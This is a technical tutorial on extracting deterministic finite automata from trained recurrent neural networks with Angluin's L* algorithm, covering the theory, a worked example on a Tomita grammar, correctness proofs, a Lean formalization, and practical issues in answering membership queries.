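# Extracting automata from recurrent networks with Angluin's L* algorithm

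## What the procedure does and what it needs

Automaton extraction means finding a finite-state machine that behaves the same way as a trained recurrent neural network. Such a network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, in the simplest use, accepts or rejects it at the end. The rule it has learned is encoded in thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can read the rule from them. A small finite-state machine can be drawn on one page, and a computer can check its properties exactly.

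One way to extract an automaton from a recurrent network is to use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin presented in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). L* reconstructs an unknown automaton from answers to questions about it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) first applied it to a given recurrent network in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, using the trained network to answer the questions.

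### Words, automata and regular languages

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols. A word is a finite sequence of those symbols, including the empty word, which has none. A language is a set of words. For example, the words over the alphabet {0, 1} that never contain 000 form a language with infinitely many members.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for every state and symbol. It reads a word symbol by symbol, following the transitions from the initial state, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. A set of words is a regular language if some DFA accepts all the words in it and no others. Many DFAs accept the same language, since one can always add redundant states, but only one, the minimal DFA, has the fewest states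 (up to renaming the states).

How many states does a language need? The Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the answer by looking at prefixes. Two prefixes can share a state if no suffix tells them apart, meaning that whatever one appends to both, the two resulting words are either both in the language or both outside it. Take the language of words without 000:

- The prefixes 0 and 10 share a state, because any continuation that produces 000 after one of them also produces it after the other.
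- The prefixes 0 and 00 need different states, because appending 0 gives 00, which is in the language, and 000, which is not.

Grouping all prefixes this way gives four groups in this example: words that already contain 000, and the remaining words split by whether they end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s. The minimal DFA therefore has four states. In general, a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many groups, and the number of groups is the number of states in the minimal DFA. L* finds these groups one after another, along with the suffixes that separate them.

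### Recurrent networks as acceptors

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one symbol to the next. It starts from a fixed initial vector h₀. At each step an update function g combines the current vector with a numerical code x for the next symbol:

hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

After the last symbol, a classifier f maps the final vector to "accept" or "reject". Training adjusts the weights of g and f until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

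In the oldest form of the update, the Elman network, g multiplies the symbol code and the hidden state by weight matrices, adds a constant vector, and applies the tanh function to the result. Most of the extraction experiments since 2018 use two later types, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Both have trainable gates that control how the state changes at each step, which makes them easier to train and better at holding information over long inputs. L* does not depend on which update the network uses. For an LSTM, which carries a separate memory vector, and for networks with several layers, the state is all the vectors concatenated. A two-layer LSTM of hidden size 100 has a state of 400 numbers.

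Described this way, the network looks a lot like a DFA, with an initial state, a deterministic transition function and a verdict for every state. But its states are vectors of real numbers, so there is no finite list of them to go through. Also, not every network has an equivalent DFA. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*, by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, points out that some recurrent architectures can count, in which case the set of words the network accepts may not be regular. A recurrent network can represent a regular language exactly, but one trained on examples is unlikely to learn exactly the intended language.

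### The teacher and its guarantee

Angluin's setting has two parties, conventionally called the learner and the teacher, although both may be programs. The learner knows the alphabet and nothing else about the language. It can put two kinds of question to the teacher:

- A membership query names one word and asks whether it is in the language.
- An equivalence query presents a whole DFA, the learner's current hypothesis, and asks whether it accepts exactly the right language. If it does not, the teacher must return a counterexample, a word on which the hypothesis is wrong.

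Angluin calls a source that answers both membership and equivalence queries a "minimally adequate teacher". L* records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, builds a hypothesis automaton from the table, and submits it as an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, it uses it to extend the table and tries again.

If the language is regular and every answer is exact, L* halts with the minimal DFA. Angluin (1988) restates in *Queries and Concept Learning* that the running time is polynomial in the number of states of that DFA and in the length of the longest counterexample.

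Membership queries alone cannot identify the target language, because any finite set of answers fits infinitely many regular languages. An example in Angluin's 1988 paper shows how much counterexamples contribute. Suppose the language contains a single binary word of length n, so that a DFA with n + 2 states accepts it. If the teacher answers equivalence queries with only yes or no, the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, since each "no" rules out at most one candidate word. For n = 30 that is over a billion. If the teacher returns counterexamples, the learner can find the word with one query by proposing the automaton that rejects everything, because the only possible counterexample is the word itself. Much of L*'s efficiency therefore comes from the teacher's ability to find rare words, which a neural network does poorly.

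Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, use a computer-checked proof to show which part of the guarantee depends on which kind of answer. If the language is regular, the membership answers are correct, and every counterexample is genuine, L\* always terminates with a DFA that has no more states than the minimal one. For the DFA to be correct, the teacher must also never confirm a wrong hypothesis.

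### Why a network can answer only half the questions exactly

To answer a membership query, one feeds the word to the network and checks whether the network accepts it. The answer is correct by definition, because the target language is the set of words the network accepts.

An equivalence query concerns infinitely many words. Fica and Otop (2025) note in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* that equivalence with an automaton is undecidable for programs in general, so practical applications of automata learning have always approximated the answer. Weiss and colleagues expected the problem to be intractable for recurrent networks too. Practitioners instead run an equivalence test, which is a finite search for disagreements between the network and the hypothesis. The test may compare the hypothesis with a partition of the network's hidden states, draw random words, or run a test suite of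 the kind software engineers use.

With all of these tests, a single run of the network confirms any disagreement found, so L* need never receive a false counterexample. If a test finds no disagreement, the hypothesis may be right, or the search may have been too short or in the wrong place. By Mascherbauer and Aichernig's result, if every counterexample is true and the network's language is regular, the extracted automaton can have too few states but never too many. If the language is not regular, no DFA is correct, and the procedure may continue until someone stops it.

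### Extraction from a fixed partition

Researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks long before they used L* to do it, mostly with a different method. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, relied on the tendency of a trained network's hidden states to cluster. They cut the range of each hidden value into q equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden states into boxes, and treated each box as one state of an automaton. Starting from the box that holds the initial vector, the method feeds in each symbol, records which box the new hidden state falls in, and repeats this from each new box until no more appear. It uses one sample vector per box to determine whether that state accepts or rejects and where its transitions lead.

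With d hidden values there are qᵈ boxes. Omlin and Giles worked with networks of 8 hidden values, so the coarsest cut, q = 2, gave a manageable 256 boxes. With 50 hidden values, the same cut gives about 10¹⁵. Later work replaced the boxes with clusters, typically by running k-means on a sample of hidden states. This keeps the automaton small, but someone has to choose the number of clusters.

Either way, the method first partitions the hidden states into regions and then derives the automaton from the partition. If a region contains hidden states that behave differently, the method does not detect the mistake. Users therefore ran the extraction with several settings and kept the automaton that scored best on some measure. The choice matters because one network can yield different automata that all fit the training set, as Omlin and Giles reported.

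Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, dropped the clustering and used a polynomial-time learning algorithm to infer a DFA from the network's inputs and outputs alone. Weiss and colleagues (2018) kept a partition but used it only to look for counterexamples to the automaton that L* proposes. The partition starts as a single region covering all hidden states, and the method splits a region only after the network's behavior shows that it contains hidden states that should be separated.

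In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues compared the three approaches on 180 two-layer networks trained on 30 randomly generated DFAs. The table gives averages over ten LSTMs for two of their settings, both with a three-letter alphabet. Agreement is with the network, measured on random words of length 100.

| Setting | Method | Time | States | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
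| Hidden size 100, 5-state target | L* with refined partition | 4 s | 5.0 | 100% |
| | Fixed boxes, q = 2 | 237 s | 40,088 | 100% |
| | k-means clusters | 70 s | 3.9 | 81% |
| Hidden size 500, 10-state target | L* with refined partition | 16 s | 10.0 | 100% |
| | Fixed boxes, q = 2 | 503 s (cut off) | 64,720 | no word covered |
| | k-means clusters | 251 s | 11.6 | 89% |

"No word covered" means that the unfinished automaton lacked a transition somewhere along every test word. L* had less of an advantage on GRUs. On those trained on five-state targets, k-means did about as well as L*, with agreement of 99% or more. Weiss and colleagues did not explain the difference between GRUs and LSTMs. They also tried no more than 31 clusters, so clustering could probably do better than these k-means figures.

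### The test languages

The same few languages turn up again and again in this literature. The most common are the seven Tomita grammars, which Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. All use the alphabet {0, 1}:

1. words consisting only of 1s
2. repetitions of 10
3. words in which no odd run of 1s has an odd run of 0s somewhere after it
4. words without 000
5. words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s
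6. words in which the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of three
7. a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty

These seven targets are easy. The largest needs only five states, and in 2018 Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for each one from a GRU in under two seconds.

Balanced parentheses are harder. The alphabet has 28 symbols, the letters a to z and the two parentheses, and a word belongs to the language if its parentheses match, with letters allowed anywhere. By the prefix test, this language is not regular, because the prefixes "(", "((", "(((" and so on each need a different number of closing parentheses and so would each need their own state. A DFA can only get the language right up to some depth of nesting. The training sets had about 44,600 words each, with balanced words nested up to 11 deep, so they don't determine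 what the networks do with deeper nesting.

The third regular benchmark is a simplified form of email address over 38 symbols (letters, digits, @ and the full stop). A valid word starts with a letter, followed by any number of letters or digits, an @, one or more letters or digits, a full stop, and one of the endings com, net or co.xy, where x and y are any two letters. For example, "ann7@site.net" is in the language, but "ann7.net" is not. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on 40,000 examples, and it correctly classified all of them and all 2,000 words in a separate test set.

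### The network's language and the target language

Extraction raises two separate questions: whether the automaton matches the network, and whether the network matches its target language, the set of words its trainers wanted it to recognise. Perfect scores like that one make it easy to confuse the network with its target language.

Suppose a network trained on Tomita's fourth grammar, the words without 000, wrongly accepts 10001. If L* proposes the correct four-state DFA for that grammar, 10001 is a counterexample because the DFA rejects it and the network accepts it. L* must then discard the DFA, even though it is correct for the grammar. The network misclassifies this counterexample, but it often classifies counterexamples correctly. For example, if an early hypothesis accepts every word and the network correctly rejects 000, then 000 is a counterexample.

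The two kinds of match also need to be measured separately. Weiss and colleagues found that the LSTMs of hidden size 50 with ten-state targets classified 91% of their test words correctly on average, while the extracted automata agreed with the networks on 88% of random words of length 100. Neither figure measures how often the automata agree with the targets.

If the target language is regular, though, an extracted automaton makes it much easier to compare the network with the target. The target can also be written as a finite automaton, and a standard algorithm either proves the two automata equivalent or produces a word on which they differ. Running the network on that word shows whether the network misclassifies it or the extracted automaton fails to match the network.

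## Running the learner: a worked example

A run of L* on Tomita's fourth grammar, the set of words that do not contain 000, takes 19 membership queries and two equivalence queries, so it is short enough to print in full.

### The observation table

The observation table has a row for each prefix in a set S and a column for each suffix in a set E. To fill the cell in row s and column e, the learner queries whether the word se (s followed by e) is in the language. Below the rows for S, the table has more rows for the words formed by adding one letter to a member of S. The rows for S are the candidate states, and the rows below them show where the transitions from those states lead. Both S and E start with only the empty word, written ε.

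If two prefixes have the same row, no suffix in E tells them apart. *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) describes the limiting case, where S and E both contain every possible word and two prefixes have equal rows exactly when they belong to the same Myhill–Nerode group. L* fills in only a finite part of that infinite table. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) points out that different rows prove that two prefixes belong to different groups. Prefixes with equal rows may still belong to different groups, because a suffix outside E may separate them.

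### Closed and consistent tables

The learner can only build a DFA from a table that is closed and consistent.

A table is closed if the row of every one-letter extension of a word in S matches the row of some word in S. If an extension's row has no match, the hypothesis would lack the state that the extension leads to, so the learner moves the extension into S and queries the network on its one-letter extensions. This happens at the start with Tomita's fifth grammar, the words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The network accepts ε and rejects 0 and 1, so the row of 0 matches nothing in S. The learner moves 0 into S and queries 00 and 01, after which the table is closed.

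A table is consistent if, whenever two prefixes in S have equal rows, adding the same letter to both gives prefixes that also have equal rows. If this fails, one state would need two different transitions on the same letter. Suppose s₁ and s₂ have equal rows, but the rows of s₁a and s₂a differ in column e. Then the suffix ae separates s₁ from s₂, and the learner adds it to E as a new column.

Once both conditions hold, the learner reads the hypothesis off the table:

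- The states are the distinct rows for S.
- The initial state is the row of ε.
- A state accepts if its row has "accept" in column ε.
- From the row of s, the letter a leads to the row of sa.

Closedness guarantees that the row of sa is one of the states, and consistency guarantees that the destination is the same whichever prefix represents the state.

### The run on Tomita's fourth grammar

Suppose a network accepts exactly the words without 000. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU for this grammar on 2,911 words, of which 1,525 were in the language. In the tables below, + means that the network accepts the word and − that it rejects it. (Most papers write 1 and 0, which would be confusing here because those are also the letters.)

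The learner begins by asking about ε, 0 and 1.

| | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | + |
| Extensions | 0 | + |
| | 1 | + |

All three rows are the same, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, because S has only one member. The hypothesis has one state, which is accepting and loops back to itself on both letters, so it accepts every word.

The learner submits this hypothesis as an equivalence query, and the teacher returns 000, which the hypothesis accepts and the network rejects. This is a realistic first counterexample because Weiss and colleagues, in their extended paper, describe giving the teacher the shortest accepted word and the shortest rejected word to check at every equivalence query. For this grammar, those words are ε and 000.

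Angluin's original rule adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S. (Weiss and colleagues used a variant that adds a suffix to E instead.) Here the learner adds 0, 00 and 000 to S and makes membership queries for the new extensions.

| | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | + |
| | 0 | + |
| | 00 | + |
| | 000 | − |
| Extensions | 1 | + |
| | 01 | + |
| | 001 | + |
| | 0000 | − |
| | 0001 | − |

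This table is closed, since both + and − appear among the rows for S, but it is not consistent. The prefixes 0 and 00 have the same row, yet adding a 0 to each gives 00, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects. The extended words differ in column ε, so the new suffix is 0 followed by ε, which is 0.

| | Prefix | ε | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | + | + |
| | 0 | + | + |
| | 00 | + | − |
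| | 000 | − | − |
| Extensions | 1 | + | + |
| | 01 | + | + |
| | 001 | + | + |
| | 0000 | − | − |
| | 0001 | − | − |

The new column separates 00 from 0, but ε and 0 still share a row. Appending 0 to each gives 0 and 00, whose rows differ in column 0. The table is inconsistent again, and the new suffix is 0 followed by 0, or 00.

| | Prefix | ε | 0 | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | + | + | + |
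| | 0 | + | + | − |
| | 00 | + | − | − |
| | 000 | − | − | − |
| Extensions | 1 | + | + | + |
| | 01 | + | + | + |
| | 001 | + | + | + |
| | 0000 | − | − | − |
| | 0001 | − | − | − |

Now the four rows for S are all different, so the table can't be inconsistent, and every extension matches one of them. The hypothesis has four states:

| State | On 0 | On 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | ε | yes |
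| 0 | 00 | ε | yes |
| 00 | 000 | ε | yes |
| 000 | 000 | 000 | no |

The four states are the four groups of prefixes that the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives for this grammar, so the hypothesis is the minimal DFA. An exact teacher confirms this at the second equivalence query.

The final table has 9 rows and 3 columns, but many of its 27 cells stand for the same word. For example, 000 fills three cells: row 0 with suffix 00, row 00 with suffix 0, and row 000 with suffix ε. The learner stores each answer, so it queries each word only once. It queried 3 words for the first table, 6 more for the second and 5 for each new column, for a total of 19. The longest have six letters, and there are 127 binary words of up to six letters.

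### Why each hypothesis is minimal

Angluin proved that a hypothesis built from a closed and consistent table agrees with every answer in the table, and that any DFA that agrees with those answers but accepts a different language has more states.

We first show that the hypothesis agrees with the table. The hypothesis starts in the row of ε. As it reads a prefix from the table, each letter takes it to the row of the prefix read so far, so it ends in the row of the whole prefix. The entry in column ε then determines whether it accepts. For a cell with a longer suffix, we take a member of S with the same row and append the first letter of the suffix to it, which gives another prefix from the table and leaves a shorter suffix. We repeat this step until the suffix is ε.

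The argument needs every prefix of a word in S to be in S, and every suffix of a word in E to be in E. L* preserves both properties whenever it extends the table. Mascherbauer and Aichernig checked whether one could drop either requirement, which would save queries, and found small examples where the hypothesis then contradicts its own table. The counterexample 000 gives two more:

- Suppose the learner had added 000 to S without 0 and 00. The table would have been closed and consistent straight away, with one accepting row and one rejecting row. But both transitions from the accepting state lead back to it, so the rejecting state is unreachable and the hypothesis still accepts 000.
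- Suppose the learner had instead added 000 to E without 0 and 00. The rows of ε, 0 and 1 would all have been + −, and the hypothesis would again have had one state that accepts everything.

The hypothesis has the fewest states of any DFA that agrees with the table. If a DFA reaches the same state after two prefixes, then adding the same suffix to each gives two strings that it either both accepts or both rejects. Prefixes with different rows must therefore lead to different states in any DFA that agrees with the table. Such a DFA needs at least as many states as S has distinct rows, and the hypothesis has exactly that many. Any other DFA of the same size that agrees with the table also has one state for each row, and the table determines its transitions, so they match those of the hypothesis.

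In the run above, four answers prove that four states are necessary. The network accepts ε, 0 and 00 and rejects 000. The suffix 0 separates the states 0 and 00, because it gives 00, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects. The same four words separate every other pair. This is what Weiss and colleagues mean when they say that concrete input to the network justifies every state of the extracted automaton. If L* returns a large automaton, the network's behavior is at least that complicated. If an automaton is extracted from a badly chosen partition, its extra states may come from the partition instead.

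The answers don't justify merging states in the same way. The final table gives the prefixes ε and 1 the same row because they agree on three suffixes. Take the faulty network from the previous section, which wrongly accepts 10001, and suppose it makes no other mistake. For this network, ε and 1 belong to different groups, since it rejects 0001 and accepts 10001. But 10001 is not among the 19 words, so the learner would fill in the same tables and propose the same four-state DFA, and only the equivalence test can expose the mistake.

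### Why L* terminates

With an exact teacher and a regular language, L* always terminates, because every failed equivalence query adds at least one state and the number of states is bounded.

To see why the number of states grows, compare the hypothesis before a counterexample with the next one:

1. The old hypothesis misclassifies the counterexample. The new one classifies it correctly, because the word is now in S and its correct answer is in the table. The two hypotheses therefore accept different languages.
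2. The learner only adds rows and columns and never changes an answer, so the new hypothesis also agrees with everything in the old table.
3. By Angluin's theorem, any DFA that agrees with the old table but accepts a different language has more states than the old hypothesis. So the new hypothesis has more states.

The Myhill–Nerode groups limit how many equivalence queries can fail. Two prefixes in the same group have equal rows, so if the minimal DFA has n states, S has at most n distinct rows. The first hypothesis has at least one state, so at most n − 1 equivalence queries can fail. For Tomita's fourth grammar the limit is three, but the run had only one failure because 000 led the learner to all three missing states.

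The repairs between equivalence queries must also end. Reid and Cao (2023), in *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton*, show that a whole run needs at most n − 1 of them. Each repair increases the number of distinct rows, because moving an extension into S to close the table adds a row that S didn't have, and adding a suffix to fix an inconsistency splits a row that two prefixes shared. In the run above, the number rose from one to two when 000 entered S, then to three and four with the two new suffixes.

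Mascherbauer and Aichernig prove that under Angluin's rule a genuine counterexample always makes the table inconsistent, as 000 did here. Suppose the table stayed consistent after the learner added the counterexample's prefixes. Then after each letter of the counterexample, the state reached by the old hypothesis would match the row of the prefix read so far. This would hold after the last letter too, so the table and the hypothesis would agree on whether to accept the whole word. But a counterexample is a word on which they disagree. With 000, the match holds for ε, 0 and 00 and fails at the last letter.

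If the language is not regular, none of this limits the run, because there are infinitely many groups and the learner can keep finding new rows.

### The Lean verification

For almost forty years these proofs existed only on paper, so a bug in a program that implemented L* could mean the guarantee no longer applied to it, without anyone noticing. In November 2026 Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and proved their results about the executable code itself. They know of no earlier computer-checked correctness proof for the classical algorithm. Their code is about 2,400 lines long, and roughly three-quarters of it is proofs.

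As the previous section explained, termination and minimality require only a regular language and genuine answers, while correctness also requires a teacher that never confirms a wrong hypothesis. The Lean theorem requires this last condition only for hypotheses with no more states than the minimal DFA, because L* never proposes larger ones.

The Lean program requires whoever defines a teacher to prove that its language is regular, because the membership query can be any function from words to yes or no. The proof is easy for a language defined by a small transition system, but for a trained network it would have to come from an analysis of the network itself, since no finite number of membership queries can establish regularity.

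The core of the formalization, including the termination proof, was written by hand. In a later revision, a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, was used to make additions, including the theorems about the final result and the proof that counterexamples make the table inconsistent. Lean checks all the proofs, which leaves human readers to check that the theorems state the intended properties.

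Mascherbauer and Aichernig also ran the program on the language of words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Their teacher tested each hypothesis on 500 random words of length 10 and all their non-empty prefixes. It found the counterexamples bb and bab, and L* stopped with four states. Random testing can miss a mistake, so the correctness theorem does not cover this run. Mascherbauer and Aichernig could still prove the result correct because they already had a four-state DFA for the language. Another of their theorems shows that any DFA for the right language with no more states than the result must be identical to it, except for the names of the states. With a trained network there is usually no such DFA to compare against.

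## Answering membership queries, including on words unlike the training data

To fill one cell of the observation table, a program encodes a word as vectors, runs the network over them and turns the final score into "accept" or "reject". Many of the words L* queries look nothing like the training data, and the network's answers on those words are hard to interpret.

### Running the network on a word

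In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) builds a membership query from two operations, reset and step. A reset returns the network to its initial hidden state. A step feeds it one letter and returns its current output and new hidden state. Each query resets the network once, then performs one step per letter. If the software can only process whole sequences, the program passes in the whole word and keeps the final output.

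Each letter enters the network as either a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the letter's own position and 0s elsewhere, or an embedding, a vector looked up in a trained table. L* uses only letters and verdicts, so the method of Weiss and colleagues is the same for both.

The encoding matters more when one letter of the automaton's alphabet corresponds to several inputs of the network. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with GPT-2 in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*. GPT-2 is a transformer, not a recurrent network, and it reads text in fragments called tokens. Each letter of their automaton was a whole word, and "medicine" was one token or three depending on whether the software put a space before it. They gave the model ten fields of study to complete "The man was trained in" and kept the two most probable, which were medicine (0.57) and engineering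 (0.43) with the space, but art (0.72) and math (0.28) without it.

Most queries share a prefix with an earlier one, so the program can avoid repeating work by storing hidden states. The word for row s and column e starts with s, so if the program has stored the hidden state after s, it only needs to run the letters of e. Running the 19 words of the worked example from scratch takes 63 steps of the network. Every prefix of those words is itself one of the 19, so with stored hidden states the program needs only 18 steps, one for each non-empty word. This requires keeping a hidden state for every prefix.

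The program can also run a batch of words through the network at once, as the rows of a matrix. This works well for filling a new column of the observation table, because all the column's words end in the same suffix. The program can stack the stored hidden states for the table's rows and run the suffix from all of them together. If the words in a batch have different lengths, the program has to pad the shorter ones and read each verdict at the word's last letter, before the padding.

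These savings matter most for networks that are hard to describe. Weiss and colleagues found that equivalence queries took under 1.5 seconds on average for imperfectly trained networks with ten-letter alphabets. But in every 1,000-second run, L* spent at least 314 seconds on the membership queries and table repairs for a single new hypothesis.

### Scores close to the threshold

The network's classifier produces a number, and the program accepts the word if that number reaches a threshold, typically a probability of 0.5. L* receives only whether the word was accepted, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect.

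L* also relies on a word getting the same answer every time, so dropout and any other randomness used in training must be switched off. Rounding can also change an answer, because the tiny errors in floating-point addition depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the batch size or the hardware. A word that scores 0.5000001 on its own might score 0.4999999 in a batch. A program that computed the three cells for 000 in the worked example separately could then put + in one and − in another.

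A cache of earlier answers, like the one in the worked example, prevents this. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) puts one between the learner and a language model, and also uses it to keep the answers consistent with examples whose labels are already known. The equivalence test should use the same cache. Otherwise it could return a "counterexample" that the table already contains with the opposite answer, and the learner would make no progress.

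The cache makes the answers consistent, but it doesn't make borderline answers more meaningful. If the network scores a word at 0.5000001, L* may still add a state because of that score.

### Turning a next-symbol network into an acceptor

Many recurrent networks, such as language models, don't classify words. A language model reads a prefix and returns a probability for each possible next symbol, including an end-of-word marker. Its training data contains only words from the language.

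Weiss and colleagues turn such a network into an acceptor by choosing a threshold t. The acceptor accepts a word if the network gives each of its symbols, and the end marker after them, a probability of at least t given the preceding symbols. They also add one artificial state to the network. The acceptor moves to this state at the first symbol whose probability is below t, then stays there and rejects. The state can be any vector that the network itself never reaches. For LSTMs and GRUs, a vector of 2s works because some of their hidden values always lie between −1 and 1.

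The threshold applies to the probability of each symbol, rather than of the whole word, so that the language can contain infinitely many words. The probabilities of all words add up to at most 1, so at most 1/t words could have a probability of t or more. With a whole-word threshold of t = 0.01, the language would have no more than 100 words.

Suppose a network over the letters a and b has learned these probabilities, which depend only on the last letter:

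| Prefix | Next is a | Next is b | Word ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, or ends in a | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Ends in b | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

For the word aab, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.32 for the letters and 0.80 for the end marker. The smallest is 0.32, so the acceptor accepts aab if t is at most 0.32. Doing the same for all words gives a different language at each of these thresholds:

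| t | Accepted words | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | all words | 1 |
| 0.05 | any number of a's, then any number of b's | 3 |
| 0.10 | any number of a's, then at least one b | 3 |
| 0.20 | any number of a's, then exactly one b | 3 |
| 0.40 | none | 1 |

Raising t can only remove words from the language, but it may make the automaton larger or smaller. All five rows use the same network, so "the network's language" is undefined here until someone picks t. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that t needs tuning.

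The size of the alphabet limits the choice of the threshold t, since at most 1/t continuations can meet it at any point. Weiss and colleagues used t = 0.1 for an LSTM trained on words of n a's followed by n b's, where at most two continuations are correct at any point. In 400 seconds they extracted automata that were right for n up to 20. For a GRU trained on three kinds of brackets with three neutral letters in between, they used t = 0.01. In that language seven continuations are correct at every point, with an average probability of at most 0.14, so a threshold of 0.1 could easily have excluded some of them.

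The extracted bracket automaton rejected the empty word, although the empty word is balanced. Weiss and colleagues attribute this error to the network. The GRU's training words had between 1 and 100 symbols, so they did not include the empty word.

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) replaces the threshold t with a tolerance that the user chooses. It adapts L* to record next-symbol probabilities instead of verdicts and to treat two probabilities as equal if they differ by less than the tolerance. The result is a probabilistic automaton, which has a next-symbol distribution in each state.

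### Words that the training data does not cover

L* chooses its queries to complete a table, regardless of how likely the words are. If the learner for the email network receives a@b.com as a counterexample, Angluin's rule adds the word's eight prefixes to S. With 38 symbols in the alphabet, the table then needs another 297 rows for the one-letter extensions, including a@@, a@b.c7 and a@b.com followed by a full stop. None of the 297 is a valid address. If @b.com later becomes a column, the learner has to ask about every row followed by @b.com, including a@b.com@b.com.

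The network answers all of these queries. Its training set had 40,000 examples, while there are more than 10¹¹ words of length seven alone. Unless the negative examples included a word like a@b.com@b.com, nothing in training determined the network's answer for it. A second network could fit the same examples equally well and give the opposite answer. Each network still gives the same answer every time for the same word, unlike a teacher that makes random mistakes.

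One view is that the network's answers on words unlike the training data should count like any others, because the aim is to describe the network as it is. Weiss and colleagues note that a large automaton isn't necessarily wrong, since the network's own answers justify every state. Muškardin goes further and uses size as a measure of accuracy, since each counterexample a test finds makes the automaton larger. Tomita's first grammar has a two-state DFA, but Muškardin extracted a 46-state automaton from a network with perfect training and validation scores. On this view the 46 states are a finding about the network, since the two-state DFA describes only the language its trainers intended.

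A practical argument also supports this view. If a deployed network can receive any string, it may receive a@b.com@b.com, and its answer then matters regardless of how the network produced it. Weiss and colleagues found misclassified email addresses because they did not limit their search to plausible addresses.

The opposing view is that words unlike the training data have no right answer and should count as undefined, because otherwise the automaton fills up with states that only describe how the network happens to extrapolate. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) make a similar point about other systems in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, where they say there is no need to learn how a traffic monitor responds to teleporting cars.

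Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues saw the effect when a language model answered membership queries about a task described in its prompt. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure, then answered yes or no anyway. The resulting automata had features that neither the description nor the labelled examples supported.

The bracket GRU shows how much can depend on this choice. The 24th hypothesis had 26 states and correctly handled many nestings up to depth three. After one more counterexample, the next hypothesis had 47 states, partly because the GRU accepts the mismatched word [([a]]), which is unlike the balanced words it was trained on. With t = 0.01, accepting this word means only that the network assigned the wrong bracket a probability of at least 0.01. The 26-state hypothesis is more useful for learning the rule the GRU mostly follows, but the 47-state one is needed to know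 every string it accepts.

The two views therefore suit different purposes. Finding errors, or proving that a network never accepts a certain kind of word, requires the network's answers on every word that could reach it. For a readable account of what the network learned, it seems reasonable to leave some words out, as long as the account states which ones. Where to draw that line is a judgment, and errors on words just outside it will go unnoticed.

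*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) adds a reference language model, which assigns a probability to every string and supplies sample strings to the learner. The network still answers every membership query, but most of the sample strings are probable under the reference model.

### Restricting queries to valid inputs

The simplest way to leave words out is to write an automaton that accepts the valid inputs and use it as a filter. Kruger and colleagues do this for systems such as network protocols, where an invalid input produces an error message and every later input produces one too. How much they gain depends on what they can assume:

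- With no filter at all, the learner can still stop each query at the first error.
- If every word the filter rejects really does lead to an error, the learner can skip those words and tell some states apart without a query.
- If the filter also rejects every word that leads to an error, the learner needs fewer equivalence queries as well.
- If the filter may be wrong in both directions, it can only suggest where to look first, and the learner still has to run the unfiltered tests.

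In a toy version of the TLS security protocol, a suite of seven test words has 18 inputs in total. Stopping at the first error reduces this to 11, and an exact filter leaves a single word of two inputs. On larger benchmarks, filters that encode strong but realistic knowledge sped up learning by orders of magnitude.

A recurrent acceptor can't report that a word is invalid. It accepts or rejects a@b.com@b.com like any other word, so the filter has to identify invalid words. The easiest choice is to answer "reject" for all of them without running the network. L* then needs no changes, because every query still has a yes or no answer and the minimal automaton is still unique. However, L* now learns the set of words that are valid and that the network accepts, so the automaton also has to describe the filter. For example, if the filter allows only words with exactly one @, the automaton will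 count @ signs even if the network doesn't.

### Teachers that may answer "don't know"

To keep the filter out of the automaton, the teacher must be able to answer "don't know" as well as "accept" or "reject". *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) traces this idea to Grinchtein, Leucker and Piterman in 2006, and Leucker and Neider later surveyed the algorithms. A validity query replaces the equivalence query. It checks whether the hypothesis agrees with all the definite answers, so a word with no definite answer can never be a counterexample.

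This undermines the way L* finds states. The table now has cells with a question mark, and two rows match if they agree in every column where both have a definite answer. Consider three prefixes p, q and r:

| Prefix | ε | 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p | + | + |
| q | + | ? |
| r | + | − |

The row of q matches those of both p and r, but p and r do not match each other, so matching rows no longer sort the prefixes into groups. The learners must decide whether q shares a state with p or with r, and each decision restricts the later ones. They make these decisions with a SAT or SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints.

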